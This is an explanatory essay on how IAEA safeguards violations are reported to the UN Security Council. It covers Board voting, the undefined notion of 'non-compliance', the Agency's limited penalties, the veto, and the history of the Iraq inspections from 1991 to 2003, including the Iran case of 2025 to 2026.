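# The IAEA's dependence on the UN Security Council for enforcement

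## How the IAEA reports a violation and who can act on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. It began work in 1957 under its founding treaty, the Statute. Under its system of checks, called safeguards, states keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the Agency tests those accounts with measurements, surveillance and visits by inspectors. When a state breaks the rules, the Agency has few means of its own to make it comply. Its main recourse is to report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions, authorise force or take no action.

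Most safeguards obligations come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept safeguards through a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for negotiating these agreements. Its stated objective is to detect in good time any diversion of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Deterrence depends on what a government expects to happen after inspectors detect a diversion,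 but the model agreement contains very little about those consequences.

Three bodies handle a suspected violation. The IAEA Secretariat, led by a Director General (currently Rafael Grossi), employs the inspectors and analysts. The Board of Governors has 35 member states. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates 13 of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Governors vote on instructions from their governments. The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve two-year terms.

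### From the inspector to the Director General

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out how an inspector's finding reaches the Security Council. Article III.B.4 provides a second route. Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model safeguards agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, describe the same process in different words. People have argued for decades over the difference between "shall" and "may" in these texts.

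| Provision | Who acts | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, XII.C | Inspectors | *Shall* report any non-compliance to the Director General |
| Statute, XII.C | Director General | *Shall* pass the report to the Board |
| Statute, XII.C | Board | *Shall* call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that the Board finds |
| Statute, XII.C | Board | *Shall* report the non-compliance to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly |
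| Statute, XII.C | Board | *May* curtail assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment if the state does not correct itself within a reasonable time |
| Statute, XII.C and XIX.B | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | *May* suspend the state's privileges and rights of membership |
| Statute, III.B.4 | Agency | *Shall* notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence; *may* also use the measures in XII.C |
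| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 18 | Board | *May* call on the state to take action that is essential and urgent for verification |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | Board | *May* make the XII.C reports if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion; *shall* give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it |

On paper, an inspector who finds a breach automatically reports it to the Director General, who automatically reports it to the Board. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who has written the fullest account of the process, calls this picture naive. According to his *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), an inspector who finds an anomaly first raises it on the spot with the plant operator or a national official. If that does not resolve it, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who informs a division director and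 the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, a post that does not appear in the Statute. The Deputy sends the Director General a monthly list of open discrepancies, most of them caused by problems such as broken equipment.

Safeguards staff have to use judgement early in the process, when they decide what to report to the Director General. In the North Korean case of 1993, the gap between the nuclear material the country had reported and what inspectors first found was 60 grams, below the 100 grams that the Agency technically treats as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought the Director General should be told anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and he suspected there was more. The safeguards staff debated this before they told the Director General.

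The Director General can also call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital, and he usually prefers to settle a matter quietly if the breach looks accidental. He submits a written report to the Board only when that fails or when the breach is serious. The Secretariat avoided the term "non-compliance" in its 2003 reports on Iran and has left the term to the Board since then. These practices protect states from false alarms and the Agency from embarrassment, but they also mean that months or years can pass before any government has to vote.

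The Iranian case of 2025 and 2026 shows the later stages. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and the Agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 31 May 2025 it sent member states a highly critical report, and the Board voted twelve days later.

### What the Board decides, and by what majority

Article VI.E of the Statute gives each member of the Board one vote and requires a simple majority of those present and voting. The Agency's budget requires a two-thirds majority, and two thirds of the members make a quorum. Some press accounts wrongly apply the two-thirds rule to findings of non-compliance, which makes a finding seem harder to obtain than it is. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", abstentions do not count. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report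 carried by MyJoyOnline; two members did not vote. In 2011 it found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with fewer than half its members in favour. Both majorities exceeded two thirds of the votes cast, so a two-thirds rule would not have changed either result.

No state has a veto on the Board. China and Russia voted against the 2011 resolution on Syria and both the 2025 and 2026 resolutions on Iran, but the Board adopted each one.

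Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board may report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no material subject to safeguards has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to show that the state has made a weapon, or even that it has tried to. The negotiators chose this wording on purpose. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on a review of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984 and that remained classified until the 1990s. According to the review, the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding because they thought clear proof of diversion was unlikely ever to turn up. The limits of inspection also make such proof hard to obtain. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that a comprehensive safeguards agreement on its own gives inspectors little reach beyond the sites and activities that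 the state has declared.

A state can trigger paragraph 19 simply by refusing to cooperate. According to Carlson, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, if a government blocks an inspection and makes no good-faith effort to satisfy the Agency some other way, the Board does not need to reach a view on diversion. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran found both that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, according to a BBC report carried by the Saudi Gazette.

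It is less clear how much evidence the Board needs. Carlson applies the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. Under that standard, the Board cannot infer that material is meant for a bomb just because it does not know the material's purpose. The text of paragraph 19 seems to require less, since the Agency may be unable to verify a state's innocence and also unable to show that the state is probably guilty. The state's protection is procedural, because the Board must take account of the assurance that existing safeguards provide and let the state respond.

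A state has no obvious way to appeal a Board finding against it under paragraph 19 of the model agreement. The agreement sends most disputes about its meaning to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides, but it excludes disputes over paragraph 19 findings and over any action the Board takes as a result. Article XVII of the Statute allows questions about the Statute itself to go to the International Court of Justice, but the Board, a political body, has the final say on whether a particular state has failed the paragraph 19 test.

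### Whether the Board must report

Under Article XII.C, the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it has found to the Security Council. The New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* reads this as mandatory, even where the Council already knows the facts. Paragraph 19 uses "may" instead. Carlson reconciles the two by reading "may" as enabling the Board to report on the basis of strong suspicion, not as permitting it to keep quiet about a breach it has found.

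The texts probably require the Board to report non-compliance, but practice has been looser. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, observes that the Board may or may not report a case even when non-compliance has clearly occurred. The duty in Article XII.C covers only non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so a Board that does not want to report can decline to make the finding without openly defying the Statute.

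The Board can also find a state in non-compliance and delay the report, since the Statute sets no deadline. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that in every case up to then except one, the report had followed the finding within days. The exception was Iran, which the Board found in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the following February. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance and left the timing and content of the report to be decided later. Reporting Iran to the Security Council required a separate resolution, which the Board adopted almost fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters, 2026). (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*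 (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, when the Board adopted a further resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium.) Between the June 2025 finding and the report, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to them.

Governors dislike reporting a fellow member to the Security Council, and some want to leave room for diplomacy. Findlay adds that the Board may prefer to keep a case in its own hands rather than send it to an unpredictable Council where any of five states can block a response. The veto can therefore influence a case long before any state uses it.

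Article III.B.4 allows the Agency to go to the Security Council without finding a state in "non-compliance". It requires the Agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The Agency could use it when suspicion is strong but the evidence falls short, or when a state leaves the NPT to build a bomb. In both 2005 and 2025, the Board invoked it alongside Article XII.C, finding that Iran's conduct raised questions of peace and security within the Council's competence.

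Diplomats and journalists usually call this step a "referral", but the Statute uses the word "report". The Agency's lawyers prefer "report" because "referral" suggests that the Board hands the case over. The Board keeps the case after reporting it. Inspections continue, the Director General still reports to the Board in Vienna, and the Board can pass further resolutions whatever the Council does.

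### Why "non-compliance" has no agreed definition

The Statute uses "non-compliance" without defining it, and the word appears in neither the NPT nor the model agreement. The Secretariat's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a state's violation of a safeguards agreement, but its examples are too broad to distinguish a clerical error from a secret enrichment plant. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, found it hard to believe that the meaning was still in dispute more than 35 years after the model agreement was adopted (*Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, 2009).

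Carlson proposes defining non-compliance as a material breach, a treaty law term for the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. This definition explains why the Statute sends such cases to the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace, and it excludes the routine errors that the Secretariat clears up every year. It does not settle hard cases, such as a failure to declare nuclear material that might be part of a weapons plan or the result of bad training at a national regulator. Carlson would presume that the failure may be part of a plan and require the state to show otherwise, but someone would still have to judge whether the state's explanation is good enough.

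Jenkins looked instead at what the Board had done. He argued that in the cases where it found non-compliance, the undeclared activities were related to producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs), and inspectors had evidence of deliberate concealment and at least grounds to suspect an intention to gain the capacity to make weapons. The Board had not demanded proof. It had, in effect, asked whether the breach had implications for international peace and security. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005 did not meet that test. Both had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

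Experts disagree about whether defining non-compliance would help. In 2009, an international commission on non-proliferation said the Board should confine itself to technical criteria and leave the politics to the Security Council. It complained that the Board had in practice applied a stricter standard than the agreements require, and that the delay over Iran had put the Agency's credibility at risk. Goldschmidt also wanted clearer criteria, because Iran had exploited the inconsistencies between its own case and others. Jenkins thought a definition was unnecessary and dangerous. He argued that a majority that wanted to protect a state could claim the state's conduct fell just outside the wording, and that no drafter could foresee every form a breach might take. He preferred that the Board treat its past decisions as something like case law. Findlay also favored keeping the Board's flexibility.

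Jenkins has a point about loopholes, but, as he concedes, his remedy is weaker because the Board does not explain its reasons. Without those reasons, its precedents don't constrain governments much. They can cite South Korea to argue for leniency or Iran to argue for severity. The 35 governments on the Board therefore have considerable freedom, which is also why they have never tried to agree on a definition.

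### The penalties the Agency can impose itself

The Agency has penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board may direct the Agency or a member state to curtail or suspend its assistance to that state. The Board may also call for the return of materials and equipment, and the Agency may withdraw them under Article XII.A.7. If a state has "persistently violated" the Statute or its agreements, the General Conference may suspend its membership privileges and rights by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation.

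These measures are weak because of their history. Findlay notes that the drafters wrote Article XII.C for projects in which the Agency would supply a country with nuclear material or equipment, which they expected in the 1950s to be its main business. A supplier can punish a customer by stopping deliveries, but the Agency never became a large supplier. A state with its own uranium, centrifuges and clandestine programme has little to lose when technical assistance stops. The Agency also cannot physically recover anything from a government that refuses to hand it over.

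A suspended state loses its voice at the Agency and some prestige, but its safeguards agreement is a separate treaty and stays in force. A state that resents the penalty can also withdraw from the Agency by written notice under Article XVIII.D, though that does not release it from its safeguards agreement either. The Agency needs cooperation to find out what the state is doing, and each penalty gives the state another reason to refuse. The Agency cannot fine a state, stop its trade or freeze its assets. Those powers belong to national governments and the Security Council.

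### What the Security Council can do, and what it may leave undone

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. This makes the Council the only body in the reporting and enforcement process that can bind states that have not consented to the particular measure. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it may order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may take military action under Article 42, which in practice means authorising member states to use their own forces.

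Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes out of fifteen, with no permanent member voting against. A resolution "automatically fails" if any of the five permanent members votes against it, however many others are in favour (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). By long-standing practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution.

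On 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board had reported Iran, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal in the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Without the vetoes, nine votes in favour would have been enough to pass the resolution. On the Board, where no member has a veto, eleven votes to two would have carried the motion.

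When a permanent member casts a veto, the General Assembly now meets to discuss it, as it did in this case on 1 October. The Assembly also receives the Board's reports of non-compliance under Article XII.C. It can debate and make recommendations but cannot impose sanctions.

A case can come to nothing even without a veto. A draft resolution may fail to get nine votes or, perhaps more often, never be put to a vote because everyone knows how it would end. Although the Statute can oblige the Board to report a case, it cannot oblige the Council to respond, because the Council is not a party to it and answers only to the Charter. Most of the obligations between the two bodies fall on the Agency. Article XVI.B of the Statute provides for the Agency to consider resolutions that UN councils adopt about it and to report, on request, on what it has done, while the Council has no comparable duty to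 the Agency.

The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the Council must decide whether there is a threat to the peace, and a safeguards breach need not be one. This caused difficulty over Syria in 2011. Israel had destroyed the suspected reactor at Dair Alzour four years earlier, and the Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that even some governments that supported the Board's resolution had trouble accepting the American argument that the ruined site threatened world peace.

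In the Iranian case the Council met on 27 October 2026, and Grossi asked Iran to give his inspectors access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, described the Board's resolution as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. Both countries had already said in a joint statement with Iran that the report to the Council had no legal basis. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom backed the resolution, and the American ambassador to the IAEA said on their behalf that it was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

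### The cases so far

The table gives Board votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

| State | Year | What the Board did | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Found non-compliance and reported it | Condemned Iraq and demanded full disclosure; inspections under a Council mandate had already begun |
| Romania | 1992 | Reported the case for information | Nothing |
| North Korea | 1993 | Found non-compliance and reported it (28–2–4) | Passed a resolution calling for cooperation, without sanctions |
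| North Korea | 2003 | Reported it again (31–0–2) | Passed no resolution |
| Libya | 2004 | Found non-compliance without a vote; reported it for information | Imposed no measures |
| South Korea | 2004 | Made no finding and no report | Not involved |
| Egypt | 2005 | Made no finding and no report | Not involved |
| Iran | 2005–06 | Found non-compliance (22–1–12); reported it just over four months later (27–3–5) | Passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, including sanctions |
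| Syria | 2011 | Found non-compliance and reported it (17–6–11) | Passed no resolution |
| Iran | 2025–26 | Found non-compliance (19–3–11); reported it fifteen months later (23–3–8) | Met on 27 October 2026 |

Writers give different totals, mostly because they define cases differently. Carlson counted the six states that the Board had declared to be in non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Findlay counts eight because he includes every state whose violations the Secretariat had brought to the Board, which adds South Korea and Egypt. Jenkins, writing before the Syrian finding, counted seven. Dates also vary slightly. Carlson lists Iran under 2006, the year of the report, although the finding came in September 2005. The second finding against Iran does not change the number of states.

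Romania's case is unusual because its own government reported the violation. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, the new government disclosed that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but separating it secretly breached Romania's safeguards agreement. The matter was resolved by the time the Director General raised it with the Board, and he gave only an oral report. The Board then told the Security Council "for information purposes only", wording it used again for Libya, which had given up its weapons programme voluntarily. The Council understood that it was not being asked to act, and took no action. Both cases ended well, but both governments had already decided to comply, so the cases reveal little about how a report affects a government that has not.

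The remaining cases are few and the states differ in almost every respect, but the size of the Board's majority does not predict the Council's response. A vote of 28 to 2 against North Korea in 1993 led to a resolution without sanctions, while a vote of 27 to 3 against Iran in 2006 led to sanctions by the end of that year. How the permanent members voted on the Board is a better guide. All five supported reporting Iran in February 2006. China voted against reporting North Korea in 1993, and Russia abstained on North Korea in 2003. Both opposed the resolutions on Syria in 2011 and on Iran in 2026.

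## Iraq from 1991 to 1998: inspections backed by the Council

The Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers in Iraq in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance three months later, based on what those inspectors had discovered. Usually the Board's finding comes before the Council acts. The case is good evidence of what the IAEA can do with the Council's support, but weaker evidence of whether a report from the Board can persuade the Council to act.

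### The programme that safeguards had missed

Before the war, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. They had no mandate to investigate the rest. In the building next to one of the reactors, Iraq was testing equipment for enriching uranium. Robert Gallucci, an American diplomat who helped run the post-war inspections, recounts that Iraqi officials later said they had driven a truck around the site ahead of the IAEA inspectors, carrying whatever they wanted to hide (*Robert Gallucci*, Yale-UN Oral History Project, 1998).

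The first post-war team arrived in May 1991 and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Iraqi staff had moved the reactors' used highly enriched uranium fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. They were less open about Tarmiya, a site Iraq described as a transformer factory. The inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, studied the team's photographs and helped to identify the site as a plant for calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. The United States had given up the method decades earlier, and according to Gallucci no intelligence service had detected it in Iraq before the war.

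The second team searched for the magnets in June. Iraqi officials kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at another camp unannounced. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove round to cut it off and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. On 7 July, with the Council threatening stronger sanctions, Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enrichment (electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical) and on separating plutonium. It also admitted to holding nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

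On 18 July, the Board adopted *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1991), a resolution sponsored by all five permanent members of the Council. The Board found a state in non-compliance with an NPT safeguards agreement for the first time and reported the case to the Council under Article XII.C.

The IAEA's record of its September Board meeting, published under the same title, describes how Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor and extracted about three grams of plutonium. Iraq called the quantity insignificant and suggested that the Agency should have asked the reactor's staff to record the work. The German governor replied that the Agency might well have exempted so small an amount if Iraq had declared it. Three grams is too little for a weapon, but the discovery was more awkward for the IAEA than that of the calutrons, because its inspectors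 had been visiting this reactor for years and had never had access to Tarmiya.

### What the Council required of Iraq

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April under Chapter VII, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with making nuclear weapons, including research. It had fifteen days to declare what it held. The IAEA's Director General was to inspect the nuclear sites, take custody of any material usable in weapons, and remove or destroy the rest of the programme.

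After Iraq's obstruction in the summer, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 707 on 15 August 1991. The resolution condemned Iraq's breach of safeguards, demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access, and allowed inspectors to fly anywhere in the country. Resolution 715, also unanimous, followed on 11 October and approved plans to monitor Iraq indefinitely so that it could not rebuild what it had lost. The Council also ordered a system for tracking Iraq's future imports of relevant goods and required reports at least every six months. Iraq did not fully accept resolution 715 until November 1993.

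| | Ordinary safeguards | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Nuclear material in peaceful activities | Also weapon components, research and factories |
| Where they go | Mainly sites the state has declared | Any site in the country |
| Flights | No right to fly over the state | Inspection and surveillance flights anywhere |
| Weapons-usable material | The state keeps it and accounts for it | The IAEA takes custody and removes it |
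| Civil nuclear work | The state may continue | Iraq must stop, except for isotopes used in medicine, farming and industry |
| Legal basis | A safeguards agreement with the state | A binding Council decision, which Iraq also accepted as the price of a ceasefire |

Resolution 687 also gave Iraq an incentive to comply. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament obligations. The veto therefore favoured enforcement, because any permanent member could keep the embargo in place by withholding its agreement. But requiring Iraq to meet every obligation weakened its incentive to cooperate with the IAEA, since it could satisfy the agency completely on nuclear matters and remain under the embargo because of a dispute over nerve gas or missiles.

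The ceasefire gave the Council's demands further weight. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the non-nuclear inspections, argued in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998) that because Iraq had formally accepted the terms, a serious breach would end the ceasefire and make new military action lawful. Governments later disagreed about who was entitled to decide that Iraq had committed such a breach.

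### Two inspectorates

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, set up an Action Team for the nuclear work on 15 April 1991. It began with about six people under Maurizio Zifferero and borrowed inspectors from the Agency's safeguards department and from governments. Chemical, biological and missile work went to a new body in New York, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), with Ekeus as executive chairman and Gallucci as his deputy. UNSCOM also had to help the IAEA. It provided aircraft and other logistical support, passed on intelligence from governments, and had the sole right to designate sites that Iraq had not declared.

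According to Ekeus, the Council gave the nuclear task to the Director General personally so that it could use the Agency's expertise without letting the Board or the General Conference negotiate over the inspections. He says it had UNSCOM choose the undeclared sites so that the IAEA would not have to fight the political battles over them.

UNSCOM and the IAEA got on badly at first. Ekeus thought the IAEA treated Iraq as innocent until proven guilty, while he read resolution 687 as putting the burden of proof on Iraq. Gallucci recalls an argument over plutonium that Iraq had produced secretly. David Kay, who was leading an IAEA team in Baghdad, faxed news of the plutonium to Vienna and New York. When Gallucci asked Zifferero what the Agency would do about it, Zifferero said probably nothing. Gallucci waited over a weekend and then had the Secretary-General tell the Council. The IAEA regarded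 this as grandstanding and insisted that all such reports go through Vienna in future.

These accounts come from UNSCOM's side, and the IAEA had a reasonable defence. Blix said his inspectors could also have found the programme if they had been given the same intelligence, freedom of movement and political support. Gallucci agreed, and credited Blix with changing the Agency's attitude within about six weeks. Thorne, who led one of the IAEA's missions, adds that the Agency's experienced staff got to work faster than UNSCOM's chemical and missile teams, which had to train people from scratch. The later successes support Blix's claim, since IAEA inspectors achieved them once they had been told where to look and had the authority to go there.

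### Four days in a car park

In September 1991 Kay led a team of 44 into Baghdad to find the paper records of the weapons programme. Gallucci had planned the operation, and The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reports that the inspectors had rehearsed it in another country. The inspectors normally told their Iraqi escorts the evening before where they wanted to go, but this time they told the escorts only to be at the hotel before dawn.

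On 23 September the inspectors entered a building in central Baghdad and found a large store of documents on nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials blocked the exit. The same day, the Council's president demanded that the inspectors be free to leave with the documents, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991). Iraqi officials nevertheless seized most of them. The Federation of American Scientists says the officials held the documents for about six hours, catalogued them and kept some.

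The next day the team went to a second building, the headquarters of the weapons programme, and refused to hand over the documents it found there. Iraqi forces would not let the inspectors take the documents out of the car park, so they stayed and slept on the papers to guard them. Kay gave telephone interviews to CNN. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said Kay wanted the papers "for CIA purposes". On 27 September Iraq agreed to let the team go and keep the documents (Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free Observers* (1991)), and the inspectors left the next day. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the release to a statement by the Council's president that threatened enforcement action.

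The documents included a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a core of fissile material. There were also payrolls and organisation charts, which showed how large the programme was. On 14 October Iraq admitted for the first time that it had researched how to make a weapon.

The threat was credible because the coalition had defeated Iraq only seven months earlier and the permanent members were united. Ten months later, inspectors had the same legal powers but fared much worse. In July 1992, UNSCOM believed that Iraq was hiding weapons documents in the Ministry of Agriculture, and its inspectors surrounded the building when Iraq refused them entry. Ekeus and the Council's president drafted a statement warning of "serious consequences", but at a closed meeting the American ambassador asked for those words to be removed. When Ekeus flew to Baghdad,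 Aziz said he knew about the deletion and asked why Iraq should let the inspectors in.

The siege lasted about three weeks, until people began attacking the inspectors with knives and Ekeus withdrew them. The United States threatened to bomb the ministry only after they had left. Iraq then opened the doors, and the inspectors found no documents inside. The Council had condemned Iraq, and no state had used its veto. According to Ekeus, Iraq held out because it had learned that the United States was reluctant to act.

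Iraq tested the Council again in January 1993 by refusing to let UNSCOM's aircraft fly in from Bahrain. The British and French ambassadors wanted Ekeus to accept a compromise, until the George H. W. Bush administration appealed to their leaders. An air strike on a nuclear-related factory followed, and Iraq lifted the restrictions the next day.

### What the inspectors removed and destroyed

Iraq had done some of the demolition itself, burying equipment in the desert and trying to blow up the calutron magnets, which proved too thick. Under the IAEA's supervision the work went as follows:

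- In September 1991 inspectors arranged the removal of six grams of plutonium, twice the amount that the Board had discussed that month.
- In October and November they crushed centrifuge rotors in a press and had the magnets cut up. They filled sealed laboratory units for handling radioactive material with cement and epoxy resin.
- On 15 and 17 November aircraft took out the unused highly enriched uranium fuel of Soviet origin, which Iraq could have turned into weapons material most quickly.
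- From April 1992 the Action Team set about destroying the buildings and equipment at Al Atheer, the site where Iraq had planned to develop and make the weapon.

The used reactor fuel took longer because it was highly radioactive and the Agency needed contractors from two countries to move and process it. Thorne found it paradoxical that Iraqi officials lied on an extraordinary scale but cooperated fully once their leaders had decided to abandon a particular lie. The officials even supplied the cutting tool for the magnets.

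On 20 August 1995, shortly after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan, Iraq handed over a large cache of documents that inspectors had not found in four years of searching. The IAEA sent two missions that autumn to follow up on the documents. By July 1997 the Agency had sent 34 teams to Iraq and carried out 573 inspections, not counting routine monitoring, according to the Iraqi National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997).

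In October 1997 the IAEA (1997) told the Council that it and UNSCOM had found nothing prohibited in more than 40 joint inspections of sites with the equipment to support a secret programme. By then the Agency had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's past work. Five matters remained unclear, and when Iraq said that they needed no further explanation, the IAEA (1997) replied that Iraq had given no grounds for this claim. A 1998 report by the IAEA said that all weapons-usable nuclear material had left Iraq and that the Agency had no indication that Iraq could still produce any meaningful amount. It also warned that no search of an entire country can prove that nothing is hidden.

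That warning was technically correct but politically damaging, because governments that wanted to ease the embargo could cite the finding while those that distrusted Saddam could cite the uncertainty. *The Foreign Service Journal (2010)* observes that the inspectors had largely rid Iraq of its banned weapons by the end, but that nobody outside the country was convinced of it.

### How the Council's support gave way

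In September 1991, Canada's governor on the IAEA Board warned his colleagues that the Council had united because Iraq was the aggressor in a war it had just lost, and that the Council might not unite against the next violator. Its unity did not last even on Iraq. In October 1997 the Council threatened travel bans on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspectors, but China, France and Russia abstained. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, which covers 1991 to 1998, records that last-minute deals averted military action in November 1997 and February 1998, while foreign support for using force was declining.

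Two of Iraq's complaints got some attention: that UNSCOM was deliberately prolonging its work so that paragraph 22 would never take effect, and that it was a cover for spying. Iraq had made the spying charge since the inspections began. Nearly 30 of the 44 people in the car park were American, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*, and the Council rejected Iraq's claim that they worked for the CIA.

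In a February 1998 interview, Gallucci answered that UNSCOM asked governments for experts and never for spies. He conceded that some of those experts might have had intelligence backgrounds without his knowing, and he declined to describe the unit that assessed information in Bahrain. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for purposes beyond disarmament. If those reports were correct, his account of how UNSCOM recruited people in 1991 does not rebut the charge. The inspectors could not have found the calutrons or the documents without national intelligence, and only a few governments had any to give. This dependence gave those governments an opportunity to collect intelligence through UNSCOM as well as supply it.

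On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections by UNSCOM or the IAEA. The Council could still agree to condemn Iraq, and did so unanimously on 9 September. It also suspended its sanctions reviews until the inspectors could work again. At the end of October Iraq halted UNSCOM's monitoring too. It backed down in mid-November under the threat of air strikes, and the inspectors returned for a month.

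In mid-December Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus at UNSCOM, reported to the Council that Iraq had not given UNSCOM the cooperation it had promised. The IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency's inspectors to do their work. On 16 December, with the inspectors already withdrawn and the Council still discussing the reports, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. They argued that earlier resolutions authorised them to use force. Russia and China condemned the attack, and France distanced itself from it.

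*Canaries in the Cooling Tower*, an article that draws lessons from Iraq about North Korea and Iran, blames infighting among the great powers for the end of the inspections. Iraq's obstruction was at least as much to blame, but Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991 and had repeatedly given way when the permanent members were united. After the bombing, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the IAEA also lost its special access, although it had nearly settled its own dispute with Iraq. Inspections under the Council's mandate did not resume until November 2002.

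## Iraq in 2002 and 2003: IAEA findings and the decision to invade

By early March 2003, a little over three months after inspections resumed, the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. The IAEA cannot make the Security Council punish a violator, and it also could not stop two of the Council's permanent members from acting against its findings.

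### Resolution 1441

In December 1999 the Council had replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, had succeeded Blix at the IAEA. Iraq kept both bodies out until September 2002. On 12 September President George W. Bush urged the General Assembly to act against Iraq, and four days later Iraq's foreign minister accepted inspections in a letter to the Secretary-General.

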